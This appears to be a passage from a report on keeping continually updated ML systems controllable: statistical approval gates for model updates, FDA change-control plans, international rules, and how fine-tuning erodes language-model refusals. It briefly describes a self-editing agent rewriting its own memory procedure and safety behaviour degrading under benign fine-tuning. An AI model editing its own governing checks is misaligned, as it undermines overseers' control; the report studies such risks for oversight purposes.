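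In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated six policies for approving model updates. They measured sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the model identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the model clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one rose.

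The two simplest policies are Fixed, which approves no updates, and Blind, which approves them all. Baseline compares each update with the first version, and Reset compares it with the last approved one, both with a 5 per cent error rate per test. BAC and BABR compare each update with every version approved so far and also limit errors across the whole series. The table gives the sensitivity under each policy in four of the simulations.

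| Policy | Updates slowly get worse (final) | Updates get better and worse in turn (final) | Training data accumulate (average over time) | Each update is a large improvement (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Blind | Not reported | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Reset | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| BAC | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
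| BABR | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating between the two. Each update met the definition of acceptable, but two in a row lowered both measures by 0.0125. Over 200 rounds, Reset approved about nine updates, and both measures fell by 0.07. BAC and BABR each approved about one update.

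Comparing every update with the original version (Baseline) prevented most of this decline, but it failed in the second simulation. The original version there was weak, with a sensitivity of 0.70, and updates improved for fifteen rounds before they began to alternate. Baseline approved about 42 of the updates, because a version much worse than the current one could still match the original. Comparing updates only with the original limits the total loss since release but does not protect later improvements. Comparing each update with all approved versions limits that loss and protects later improvements too.

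In the third simulation, the gate delayed the improvements but did not prevent them. Blind approval averaged 0.92 and BAC 0.83, but both ended at about 0.95.

### Spreading an error budget over many updates

The hospital can also limit the chance of a mistake across the whole series. If it will accept a 5 per cent chance of at least one bad approval in 24 updates, it can allow each test an error rate of 0.05/24, or about 0.2 per cent. If it doesn't know how many updates there will be, it can allow update number *t* an error rate of 0.05/(*t*(*t* + 1)). The allowed rate is then 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.045 per cent for the tenth and 0.0005 per cent for the hundredth, and the total never exceeds 5 per cent.

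The number of cases needed per test grows much more slowly than the number of updates the budget covers. To keep an 80 per cent chance of approving an update as good as the reference, the hospital needs about 2.2 times as many cases per test with a budget for 24 updates as with no budget. The coding assistant needs 3.8 times as many with a budget for a year's updates, of which there are about 1,750. But if a budget has to last indefinitely, later updates get ever smaller shares, and eventually the gate will reject nearly all useful updates.

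BAC avoids this by limiting errors within a moving window. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds could be at most 0.2. Each test used part of this error budget, and that part became available again once the test had left the window. Over ten years of monthly updates, this limit still allows up to an expected 1.6 bad approvals. BABR also adds to the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues concede that none of their policies can control errors indefinitely and also approve good updates quickly. They suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic gate in between.

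### Using the same test set again

Labelled test cases are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse them. But each result gives them information about the test set, and later updates can then fit its chance patterns. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 random attributes for each case and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could be expected to get more than half of new cases right. A simulated analyst then chose 500 attributes that happened to correlate with the labels in both the training set and the test set. A classifier built on these attributes scored over 63 per cent on both sets.

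A yes-or-no answer from a gate reveals less than a score but can still mislead. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer kept making changes in the direction the gate had last approved. With an error rate of 10 per cent per test, the gate approved at least one inferior update in 75 per cent of runs. By the end, it had certified an AUC gain of at least 0.02 when the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

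To be safe, the overall error limit has to cover every update the developer might have proposed after each possible sequence of test answers. With 15 yes-or-no tests, there are 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 such updates. Dividing a 10 per cent error rate equally among them allows each only 0.0003 per cent, a limit so strict that few updates can pass.

Feng and colleagues recycle the budget. When the gate approves an update, the share used for that test passes to later tests. This is safe because the budget limits the chance of making *any* bad approval. A correct approval is not an error, and after a wrong one, further errors can't change whether a bad approval was made. The researchers also account for the similarity between successive versions, whose errors tend to coincide. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 chances to update, the equal division approved an average of two updates and reached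 a final AUC of 0.75. The best recycling method approved an average of 5.5 and reached 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care data, where the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, keeps the test set hidden and controls what the developer learns from it. For each new version, it compares the score on the training data with the score on the test data. If they differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it gives the developer only the training score. Otherwise, it gives the test score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63 per cent.

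The proof behind Thresholdout needs far more data than a hospital has. With a budget of five and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 5.8 million cases to answer 24 questions to within 0.1. Standard bounds give the same accuracy with a new sample of about 350 cases for each question, or 8,300 in all. The experiment worked with 10,000 test cases because it used looser settings than the proof allows. Thresholdout is better suited to a company that asks thousands of questions of a very large test set.

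### When future patients differ from the test patients

These budgets rely on future cases resembling the test cases. In Feng, Emerson and Simon's fifth simulation, the versions' relative performance changed over time, so an update could do better during the test and worse afterwards. The BAC gate ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, lower than the 0.77 the first version would have had if it had been frozen.

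In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) tries to learn how strictly to screen updates. The method runs several approval policies side by side, from blind approval to repeated tests, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. One policy always declines to make a prediction and takes a fixed loss instead, which puts an absolute limit on the average loss. The proof assumes a known limit on how quickly any version can get worse. The guarantee can also be loose, and in the simulations it allowed an average loss 60 per cent above that of the first version.

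Feng also tested the method on records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients, with a model that predicted deaths in hospital and was retrained every quarter. The frozen model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. The method, which learns how to approve updates, kept the average loss near 0.08, while approving every update lowered it to 0.075. The approval step made predictions slightly less accurate on these data because the updates were good, though nobody could have relied on that in advance.

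Another approach is to make every update too small to do much damage. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, leave the original model unchanged and learn a correction to its score. The simplest correction has two numbers, which shift and stretch the predicted risks. The method starts by assuming that little correction is needed and revises that assumption as outcomes arrive. Updates take effect without prior approval, but the method guarantees that the average loss over the whole period won't exceed the original model's by more than a set amount, however the patients change.

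With *d* numbers in the correction and *T* patients, that amount grows roughly as

(*d*/*T*) log(1 + *T*/*d*)

Ignoring constant factors, this comes to 0.012 for two numbers and 1,000 patients. For thirty numbers it is 0.106, which would be useless for a model whose loss started at about 0.1. The guarantee therefore suits a small correction to the hospital model much better than a complete refit, and it is useless for the coding assistant, which has billions of weights.

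Feng and colleagues tested the method on 108,002 hospital admissions, using a model that predicts COPD, a chronic lung disease. An index of calibration error fell from 1.53 to 0.69, and to 0.45 in a variant that assumes patients will change. Combining the original model with a regularly refitted one raised the AUC from 0.904 to about 0.925. Refitting alone raised the AUC almost as much but had no guarantee. The guarantee covers only average performance, so the corrected model can still be worse than the original for a while, or for one group of patients throughout.

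### Building the test into the learner

A developer can also make the test part of the learning algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, call such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user defines a measure *g* of undesirable behaviour, with values above zero being unacceptable, and a tolerated probability δ. If *a*(*D*) is the model that the algorithm produces from data *D*, the algorithm must satisfy

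Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm uses one part of its data to choose a promising candidate and the rest to test whether *g* is acceptable with enough confidence. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found", and the operator keeps the existing version.

Safe policy improvement applies this idea to systems that choose actions. The learner must use records of what happened under an old policy to show that a new one would do no worse before anyone tries it. Importance sampling is a common way to estimate this. It gives more weight to records of actions that the new policy would choose more often. If the old policy gave a high dose 10 per cent of the time and the new one would give it 50 per cent of the time, each high-dose record counts five times. Over ten such decisions in a row the weight is 5¹⁰, nearly ten million, so a few records can dominate the estimate.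 The method therefore works best for short sequences of decisions or small policy changes.

Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian learner on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. It adjusted the rule for calculating insulin doses before meals, and *g* measured whether low blood sugar had become more common than under the initial rule. In 200 trials, it found improvements with one to five months of data and never returned a rule that made low blood sugar more common. An ordinary learner often did, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

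The guarantee assumes that future days come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the patient takes up jogging, the old test no longer shows that the doses are safe. The guarantee also covers only one run. A learner that runs every month with δ = 0.05 can have the same 71 per cent chance of at least one error over two years, unless someone sets an error budget for all the runs together. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not prevent bad behaviour that the user never thought to define.

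### Gates for language models

That last limit matters more for the coding assistant than for the hospital model, because no single score describes everything the assistant does. Suppose the company tests each version on 1,000 programming tasks. The old version solves 800. The new one solves 60 that the old one failed, but fails 30 that the old one solved. It would pass an ordinary statistical test of the average score, since a net gain this large would rarely happen by chance. But if all 30 new failures are among the 50 tasks that concern security, the new version is dangerous.

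*TAME* (2026), which reviews gates for systems that repeatedly improve themselves, describes one called SAGE that limits such losses. SAGE requires a significant net gain and also caps the share of previously solved tasks that the new version may fail. Here that share is 30/800, or 3.75 per cent, so a cap of 2 per cent would stop the update, but a cap of 5 per cent would let it through, even with all the losses in security. The company would need a separate test for each category, including security, in which it could not tolerate a decline.

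Fast updates also make the choice of reference more important, because small losses add up sooner if a company compares each version only with the one before. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses a better measure for this, the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from any earlier version to any later one. A system that goes from 0.80 to 0.90 and then to 0.82 has a drawdown of 0.08, although it ends above its starting point. The paper derives an upper limit on the expected drawdown for its gate. (A later section covers gates for changes that a system makes to itself, such as the one in *SGM* (2025).)

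If 100,000 customers each had an assistant that learned daily, the company would have 36.5 million versions a year to test. It could test a random sample instead. If all 300 versions in a sample passed, the company could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent were faulty, but nearly 1,000 customers could still have a faulty assistant. A sample can therefore justify approving the update rule, but not any particular customer's version.

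### The hospital model

The hospital has one version at a time and staff who control every update, so a gate should suit it well. The difficulty is the number of patients. Suppose 30 patients a week deteriorate, and the hospital wants to show that a refitted model misses at most five percentage points more of them than the reference does. Both versions score the same patients, so only the patients on whom they disagree affect the comparison. If that is 6 per cent of those who deteriorate, an 80 per cent chance of approving an equally good update requires

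*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.06 / 0.05² ≈ 150

That takes five weeks. Spreading a 5 per cent error budget over 24 monthly updates raises the number of cases needed for each update to 330 and the wait to 11 weeks, so the hospital cannot test monthly updates on new patients before approving them. It could test quarterly updates this way, since eight updates in two years need about 270 cases each, which take nine weeks to collect. A margin of two points would take more than a year per update, as would a separate five-point test for any group that makes up less than about a sixth of the patients who deteriorate.

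A quarterly gate also means that a model fitted in March and tested from April to June goes into use in July. If a new treatment arrives in April, the hospital has to keep using a model it knows is out of date. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* argues more broadly that approving only locked systems strongly limits how much machine learning could benefit patients. The hospital could reduce the delay by allowing a two-number correction between quarterly updates, with Feng and colleagues' guarantee on the average loss.

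Treatment can bias the comparison in favour of the new version. Suppose each version would catch 80 of 100 patients who would deteriorate without treatment, including three that the other misses. Doctors see only the current version's alerts and prevent half of the deteriorations it flags, leaving 60 in the records. The current version appears to have missed 20 of these, or 33 per cent, and the new one 18.5 on average, or 31 per cent. Although the two are equally good, the new version looks 2.5 points better, which is half of the five-point margin.

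A definition for the hospital could therefore require a quarterly gate that compares each update with every approved version, using a five-point margin. It could also allow at most a 5 per cent chance of any bad approval in two years and set an absolute limit on the share of patients the model misses. Staff could check the gate by submitting deliberately damaged models, testing them on old records, and counting how many pass. The records should predate the hospital's use of alerts, so that treatment prompted by the model does not distort the result.

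## Controllable as bounded: changes agreed in advance, in medicine and in law

A company that designs its own test for updates can also loosen it. If updates keep failing with a five-point margin, the company can change the margin to ten points, and its customers may never find out. Medical device regulators can prevent this by agreeing with the manufacturer, before the device is released, on the test and a list of the changes that may be made if they pass it. In this sense, a system is controllable if every update is of a kind that an outside authority approved in advance and has passed the test approved for it.

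### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a specific version of a device for a specific use. The manufacturer generally has to apply again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits an artificial hip that engineers redesign every few years, but not a risk model that changes every month. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k), the most common type of application, within 90 days of review, and by then the model would have changed about three more times.

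In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper that divided medical algorithms into two kinds. A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input, and use does not change it. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from the data it processes in use. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, gave two examples of locked algorithms at the time (Zagoudis, 2019). IDx-DR detects eye disease caused by diabetes, and Viz.AI's Contact looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Only the manufacturers could change these algorithms, and they had to verify each change by hand.

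"Locked" is close in meaning to "frozen", but a system can be one without being the other. A language model with fixed weights that picks its words partly at random is frozen, but it can give different answers to the same question, so it does not fit the 2019 definition of a locked algorithm. A manufacturer can also replace a locked device with a new locked version every month, which may bring as much change for a patient as an algorithm that learns.

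### How US law came to allow planned changes

The 2019 paper proposed that manufacturers could describe future changes in their original application. Congress gave this idea a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. A manufacturer does not have to apply again for a change consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has authorised. The FDA may set performance requirements for such changes, and may require the manufacturer to give notice if the device stops working as intended under the plan.

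Section 515C covers many kinds of device. The FDA's advice on AI is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024). The August 2025 version recommends the same three-part plan, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes six worked examples and a set of limits that match the earlier text.

A manufacturer must follow its authorised plan, although the guidance itself is not binding. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the FDA will generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The FDA can then have the devices seized or ask a court to stop the sales.

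### The three parts of a plan

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each intended change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates are expected, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

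The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change, under four headings:

- Data management covers where new data will come from and how the manufacturer will keep test cases away from the people training the model. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers a change, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift.
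- Performance evaluation covers the study design, the statistical tests and the pass marks.
- Update procedures cover how the manufacturer will install the new version, inform users and monitor the results.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then describes how one change affects another and what they do in combination.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. This limits bio-creep but does not fully protect later improvements. Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 0.70, improves to 0.80 and then loses 0.02 at each of five updates. If each comparison allows a loss of up to 0.03, every update can pass both, and the device ends up back at 0.70. The approval policies that Feng, Emerson and Simon found most reliable compared each update with every approved version, a step the FDA's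 guidance does not include.

A manufacturer that cannot resolve an update's test failure must record the failure and drop the update. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) notes that a clarification in the final guidance allows a retest if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. That is sensible if a scanner broke during the test. But an update that should be rejected, with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, has nearly a 10 per cent chance if it is tested twice, so the check for an unrelated cause needs to be strict.

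### What still needs a new application

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its "indications for use", which specify the condition and the patients it is for. The FDA thinks it would find most changes to either hard to judge in advance. Its examples show where the limits fall:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
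| Skin lesion software | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling the software to patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes | Adding a function that detects a collapsed lung |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients who had too little data before | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

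The collapsed-lung function needs a new application even though it is as accurate as the feeding-tube function. In the ventilator example, the change was on the list, but the manufacturer could not carry out the test it had promised. A plan therefore authorises a change and a method together.

Changing the plan generally requires a new application too. The self-editing agent would violate such a rule almost immediately, because editing its own memory procedure is comparable to a manufacturer rewriting its modification protocol. A regulator could allow the agent to add notes to its memory under a plan, but would have to prevent it from editing the code that governs those notes.

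The FDA says it will consider plans for devices that update themselves, but it notes that automatic changes add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on how far such changes can go. A plan may also allow local changes, which differ between hospitals or patients, if it describes the local conditions that justify them. A device that adapts monthly at each of 200 hospitals would have 2,400 versions a year to check, and each hospital would need labelling that describes its own version.

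Another rule prevents unreviewed updates from becoming the standard for other products. Most manufacturers get a device cleared through a 510(k) by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, section 515C requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version of the older one that existed before any planned changes. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version itself.

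### A worked example: the intensive care alarm

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices reads heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels in intensive care, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data. Each update must significantly reduce false alarms and keep sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's.

The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original catches 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer tests both versions on 1,000 episodes of instability. The original catches 900 and the retrained version 890. They disagree on 90 episodes, which gives a standard error of about √90/1,000 = 0.0095. The test from the previous section then gives

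−0.010 − 1.645 × 0.0095 = −0.026

This is above −0.03, so the update passes on sensitivity. With only 400 episodes and the same proportions, the result would be −0.035 and the update would fail. Suppose also that false alarms fall from 400 to 320 in 2,000 periods when patients were stable, which is a statistically significant drop if the two versions mostly agree. The manufacturer can then install the update, revise the labelling, tell users and keep a record, without applying to the FDA.

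In the FDA's other scenario for this device, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this but has to apply again, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions. The ability was a side effect of ordinary retraining. The manufacturer noticed it by chance, since the planned tests measured false alarms and sensitivity and were not designed to find it.

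### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use PCCPs for AI so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examines AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It reports plans for 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4 per cent, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

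Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, 15 of them in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The 28 from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Poor records may explain part of the difference. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the study's reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand.

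All three studies find plans for only a minority of AI devices, though the radiology figures suggest that use is growing. The planned changes in radiology are mostly retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a "missed opportunity" and think manufacturers face barriers that nobody has yet identified. Some manufacturers may have little to gain, since a company that updates its product every three years might find it easier to file a new application than to predict its changes in advance.

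The manufacturer of Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring, has used one such plan to update the device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the manufacturer compared the two versions' results in subgroups of patients. The FDA had authorised these steps along with the original device. But Fibresolve is locked, and the update was a single planned replacement.

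Continuous learning in use remains rare or absent among authorised devices. In October, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) described marketed AI devices as "generally locked" in *AEGIS*. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 such devices by June of that year. The public summaries of the 34 radiology plans did not mention continuous performance monitoring or a set level of drift that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may keep trade secrets out of those summaries, so the full plans could contain both. Still, a hospital that buys one of these devices cannot tell from public documents what would cause the device to change.

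### Japan, the joint principles and the EU

Japan introduced a similar scheme in September 2020, called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice). A manufacturer asks the authorities to confirm a plan for future changes. When it later makes one of those changes and the results match the plan, it files a notification instead of applying for approval. Like section 515C, the scheme is not limited to AI. The notifications give the Japanese authorities a list of the planned changes that have been made, while under the American scheme the manufacturer keeps the record of each routine update.

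The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five joint principles for change plans in 2023. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole lifetime. These principles have no legal force and set no numerical limits, but they make it easier for a manufacturer to write one plan for three countries.

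Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after release that either alters the system's intended purpose, or affects whether the system still complies and was not foreseen by the provider in the original assessment. But if the system continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

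The exception covers changes "to the high-risk AI system and its performance", so a provider who wrote only that the weights will change with use would not seem to qualify, because that describes the mechanism and gives no limit on the results. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail is enough, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate law on medical devices. Manufacturers have to satisfy both laws. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that the EU does not yet have a procedure equivalent to the PCCP.

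Article 15(4) adds a duty that has no close counterpart in the FDA's guidance. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The hospital model is exposed to this risk whenever staff refit it on the records of patients whom its own alerts have helped. (The section on feedback covers how such loops work.)

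Article 15 is one of the high-risk requirements, which start to apply in December 2027 or, for AI in products such as medical devices, in August 2028. Article 43(4) matters from the same dates, because a conformity assessment checks those requirements. Systems already on the market by then come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A locked system could therefore stay outside the rules for years, while a system that keeps changing is more likely to come under them.

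| Scheme | Legal force | Who accepts the list of changes | What happens at each planned update |
|---|---|---|---|
| US PCCP | Binding once authorised | The FDA | The manufacturer tests the update and keeps a record |
| Japan's IDATEN | Binding | The Japanese authorities | The manufacturer tests the update and notifies the authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Binding, but not yet in effect for high-risk systems | The provider, with an outside assessor where the law requires one | The provider stays within its technical documentation |
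| US–UK–Canada principles | None | Each country's regulator | Each country decides |

Aviation regulators make a similar distinction and have been more cautious about allowing systems that keep learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, which are static in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in flight or between flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. One reason for caution is that aviation safety relies heavily on identical aircraft. If an inspector finds a fault in one, the operator can look for it in all the others, but copies of a learning system may differ after a year on different routes.

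### The dispute over locking

*Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) argues that locking an algorithm does not keep its risk constant, because patients, treatments and equipment continue to change. It recommends that regulators put less effort into planning for future changes to the algorithm and more into continuously monitoring its risk in use, whether or not it is locked.

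The history of EuroSCORE supports them, since its predictions moved far from actual death rates although the model stayed the same. Afdideh and colleagues summarise a later study by Babic and colleagues, which examined 943 reports of adverse events involving 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The FDA's reporting system works case by case, and a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event. A device can therefore deteriorate for years without anyone being required to report it, which is a serious gap in a system that relies on locking.

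*Continual learning in medical devices* (Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim, 2021) accepts that devices may learn in use but calls for testing to continue while they do. This position is closer to the PCCP than Babic and colleagues' is, because it keeps a test for each change. With the shortage of patients described in the previous section, though, many hospitals would have to either let the device learn more slowly or accept weaker evidence.

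The case for locking is partly practical. When a patient comes to harm, investigators can identify the version involved and run it again. Doctors can get to know a device's weaknesses, and a study of it at one hospital has some relevance to others. Locking also doesn't depend, as monitoring does, on someone detecting a problem in time. A hospital may need months to detect a modest decline, and a bad update can do damage in the meantime.

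Both sides are right, because checks before release protect against bad updates and monitoring afterwards protects against a changing world, so a regulator needs both. The regulator must still decide how much uncertainty to tolerate before release in return for monitoring afterwards. The FDA has said in earlier guidance that data collected after release can sometimes fill gaps in the evidence, but FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* observes that in practice the agency has been reluctant to make this trade.

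Neither a list of changes nor a good monitor can resolve a situation in which both the new version of a model and the version in use are failing. Afdideh and colleagues built a procedure that decides separately, each time a model is retrained, whether to approve the new version and whether to raise an alarm about the one already in use. In one round of testing on a sepsis model, they deliberately corrupted 25,000 training records, and the new version's sensitivity fell to 0.43. The procedure rejected it, but also raised an alarm because the version in use was failing on the same data. In a real hospital, staff would then have no safe model to use. A change plan should therefore cover how to work without the device, as well as which updates are allowed.

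### Whether a list of changes can work for a general-purpose model

The FDA now has to consider devices built on large language models. In June 2026, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced clearance for what it calls the first medical software with language models that deal directly with patients. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which asks 26 questions and proposes no policy change, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as giving competing views on how to regulate these devices.

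A company that sells a medical device may not control the model inside it, because a developer that rents it a language model may change that model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the range of responses that the FDA is considering, from having the manufacturer only document such changes internally to requiring authorisation before it puts them into effect. A PCCP is one possible way to manage authorisation, but a manufacturer can't describe in advance a change that somebody else will choose. It could instead insist on a fixed version in its contract, or promise to run a set of tests whenever the model changes. The tests would work only if the manufacturer finds out about the change, and the developer may not announce it.

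Even a company that owns its model cannot list all the effects of a change in advance, though it can easily describe the change itself. The coding assistant's plan could cover every update in one line, "retrain all the weights on users' sessions every five hours". In the intensive care example, retraining gave a model with a single job an ability that nobody had planned. A model that writes code, explains contracts and gives medical advice could change in far more unplanned ways.

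Device law deals with side effects mainly through the intended use. If software is authorised only for checking feeding tubes, the manufacturer can't sell it for anything else, whatever it has learned to do. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, because its users choose the uses. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) contrasts traditional software, which accepts a limited range of inputs, with generative AI tools, which accept open-ended requests and can answer similar prompts differently. A test of these tools therefore covers a smaller part of what they may face.

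A company could replace the intended use with a long list of things that must not get worse. Suppose it sets 200 independent tests, and each wrongly rejects a harmless update 1 per cent of the time. The chance that a harmless update passes them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the company would reject about 87 per cent of its harmless updates. It could make each test more lenient, but then it would miss real losses more often. More test data would reduce both kinds of error, but only for the 200 things on the list.

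Continual learning also weakens rules that depend on what a model was like when its developer finished it. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches a model to discriminate illegally against clients. The original developer had taken effective precautions, a second company had adapted the model for insurers, and the agent did not intend the result. A regulator could inspect each user's copy, but that would be intrusive and expensive. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators may instead control how developers allow their models to change.

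In the notation used earlier, this means approving the update rule *U* and a boundary around the states *z* it may produce, instead of a list of individual changes. This is feasible for an assistant that keeps its weights fixed and learns only through a page of notes on each user. The regulator could approve a maximum length for the notes, a list of forbidden subjects and a ban on including instructions. Nobody yet knows how to draw a boundary that limits the behaviour of an assistant that retrains all its weights, so the developer would have to test each version instead.

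An outside auditor could test this kind of control in two ways. The first is to examine 60 versions or memories drawn at random from the past year. If all 60 were within the agreed bounds, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the year's versions were outside them. The second is to submit updates that break the plan, such as one that adds a forbidden subject to the notes or uses an unapproved test set, and count how many reach users. If any do, the developer is not reliably enforcing its list of permitted changes.

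## Controllable as stable: keeping safe behaviour while learning

If nobody can draw a boundary around a model's weights that limits its behaviour, a developer can still set a limit on the behaviour itself. In this sense, a system is controllable if its measured safety behaviour stays within a stated distance of its level at release after any permitted sequence of updates. Let *s*(*z*) be a safety score for the system in state *z*, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses, and let ε be the largest acceptable loss. The system is stable if

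*s*(*z*) ≥ *s*(*z*₀) − ε

for every state *z* that permitted updates can produce from the release state *z*₀.

Researchers usually report two figures, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test that used only harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, measured on requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

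A gate can block any update that breaks the condition, but if it blocks every update, the system cannot learn. Stability therefore depends on the update rule, which has to let the system learn without often producing versions that break the condition.

### Why a model can forget to refuse

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They usually measure it as the drop in accuracy on an old task from just after the network learned it to after later training. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), training language models on a series of new tasks erodes their general ability, instruction following and safety.

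Refusals are as easy to forget as anything else, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, they depend on the same weights as the model's other skills. Let *g*ₙ be the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the error on the new task fastest, and *g*ₛ the same direction for the error on safety examples. Training moves the weights a small step η against *g*ₙ, which changes the safety error by about

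−η (*g*ₙ · *g*ₛ)

If *g*ₙ = (2, −1) and *g*ₛ = (0, 1), the product in brackets is −1, so the step reduces the error on the new task but raises the safety error. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to prevent this, because the safety examples are no longer in the training data.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a language model's safeguards. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 2 with seven billion weights, to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on an ordinary task. Its attack success rate was 66 per cent after 5,000 school maths problems, 46 per cent after 10,000 programming examples, and only 6 per cent after 5,000 film reviews. None of this data was harmful, so a filter for dangerous content would have let all of it through.

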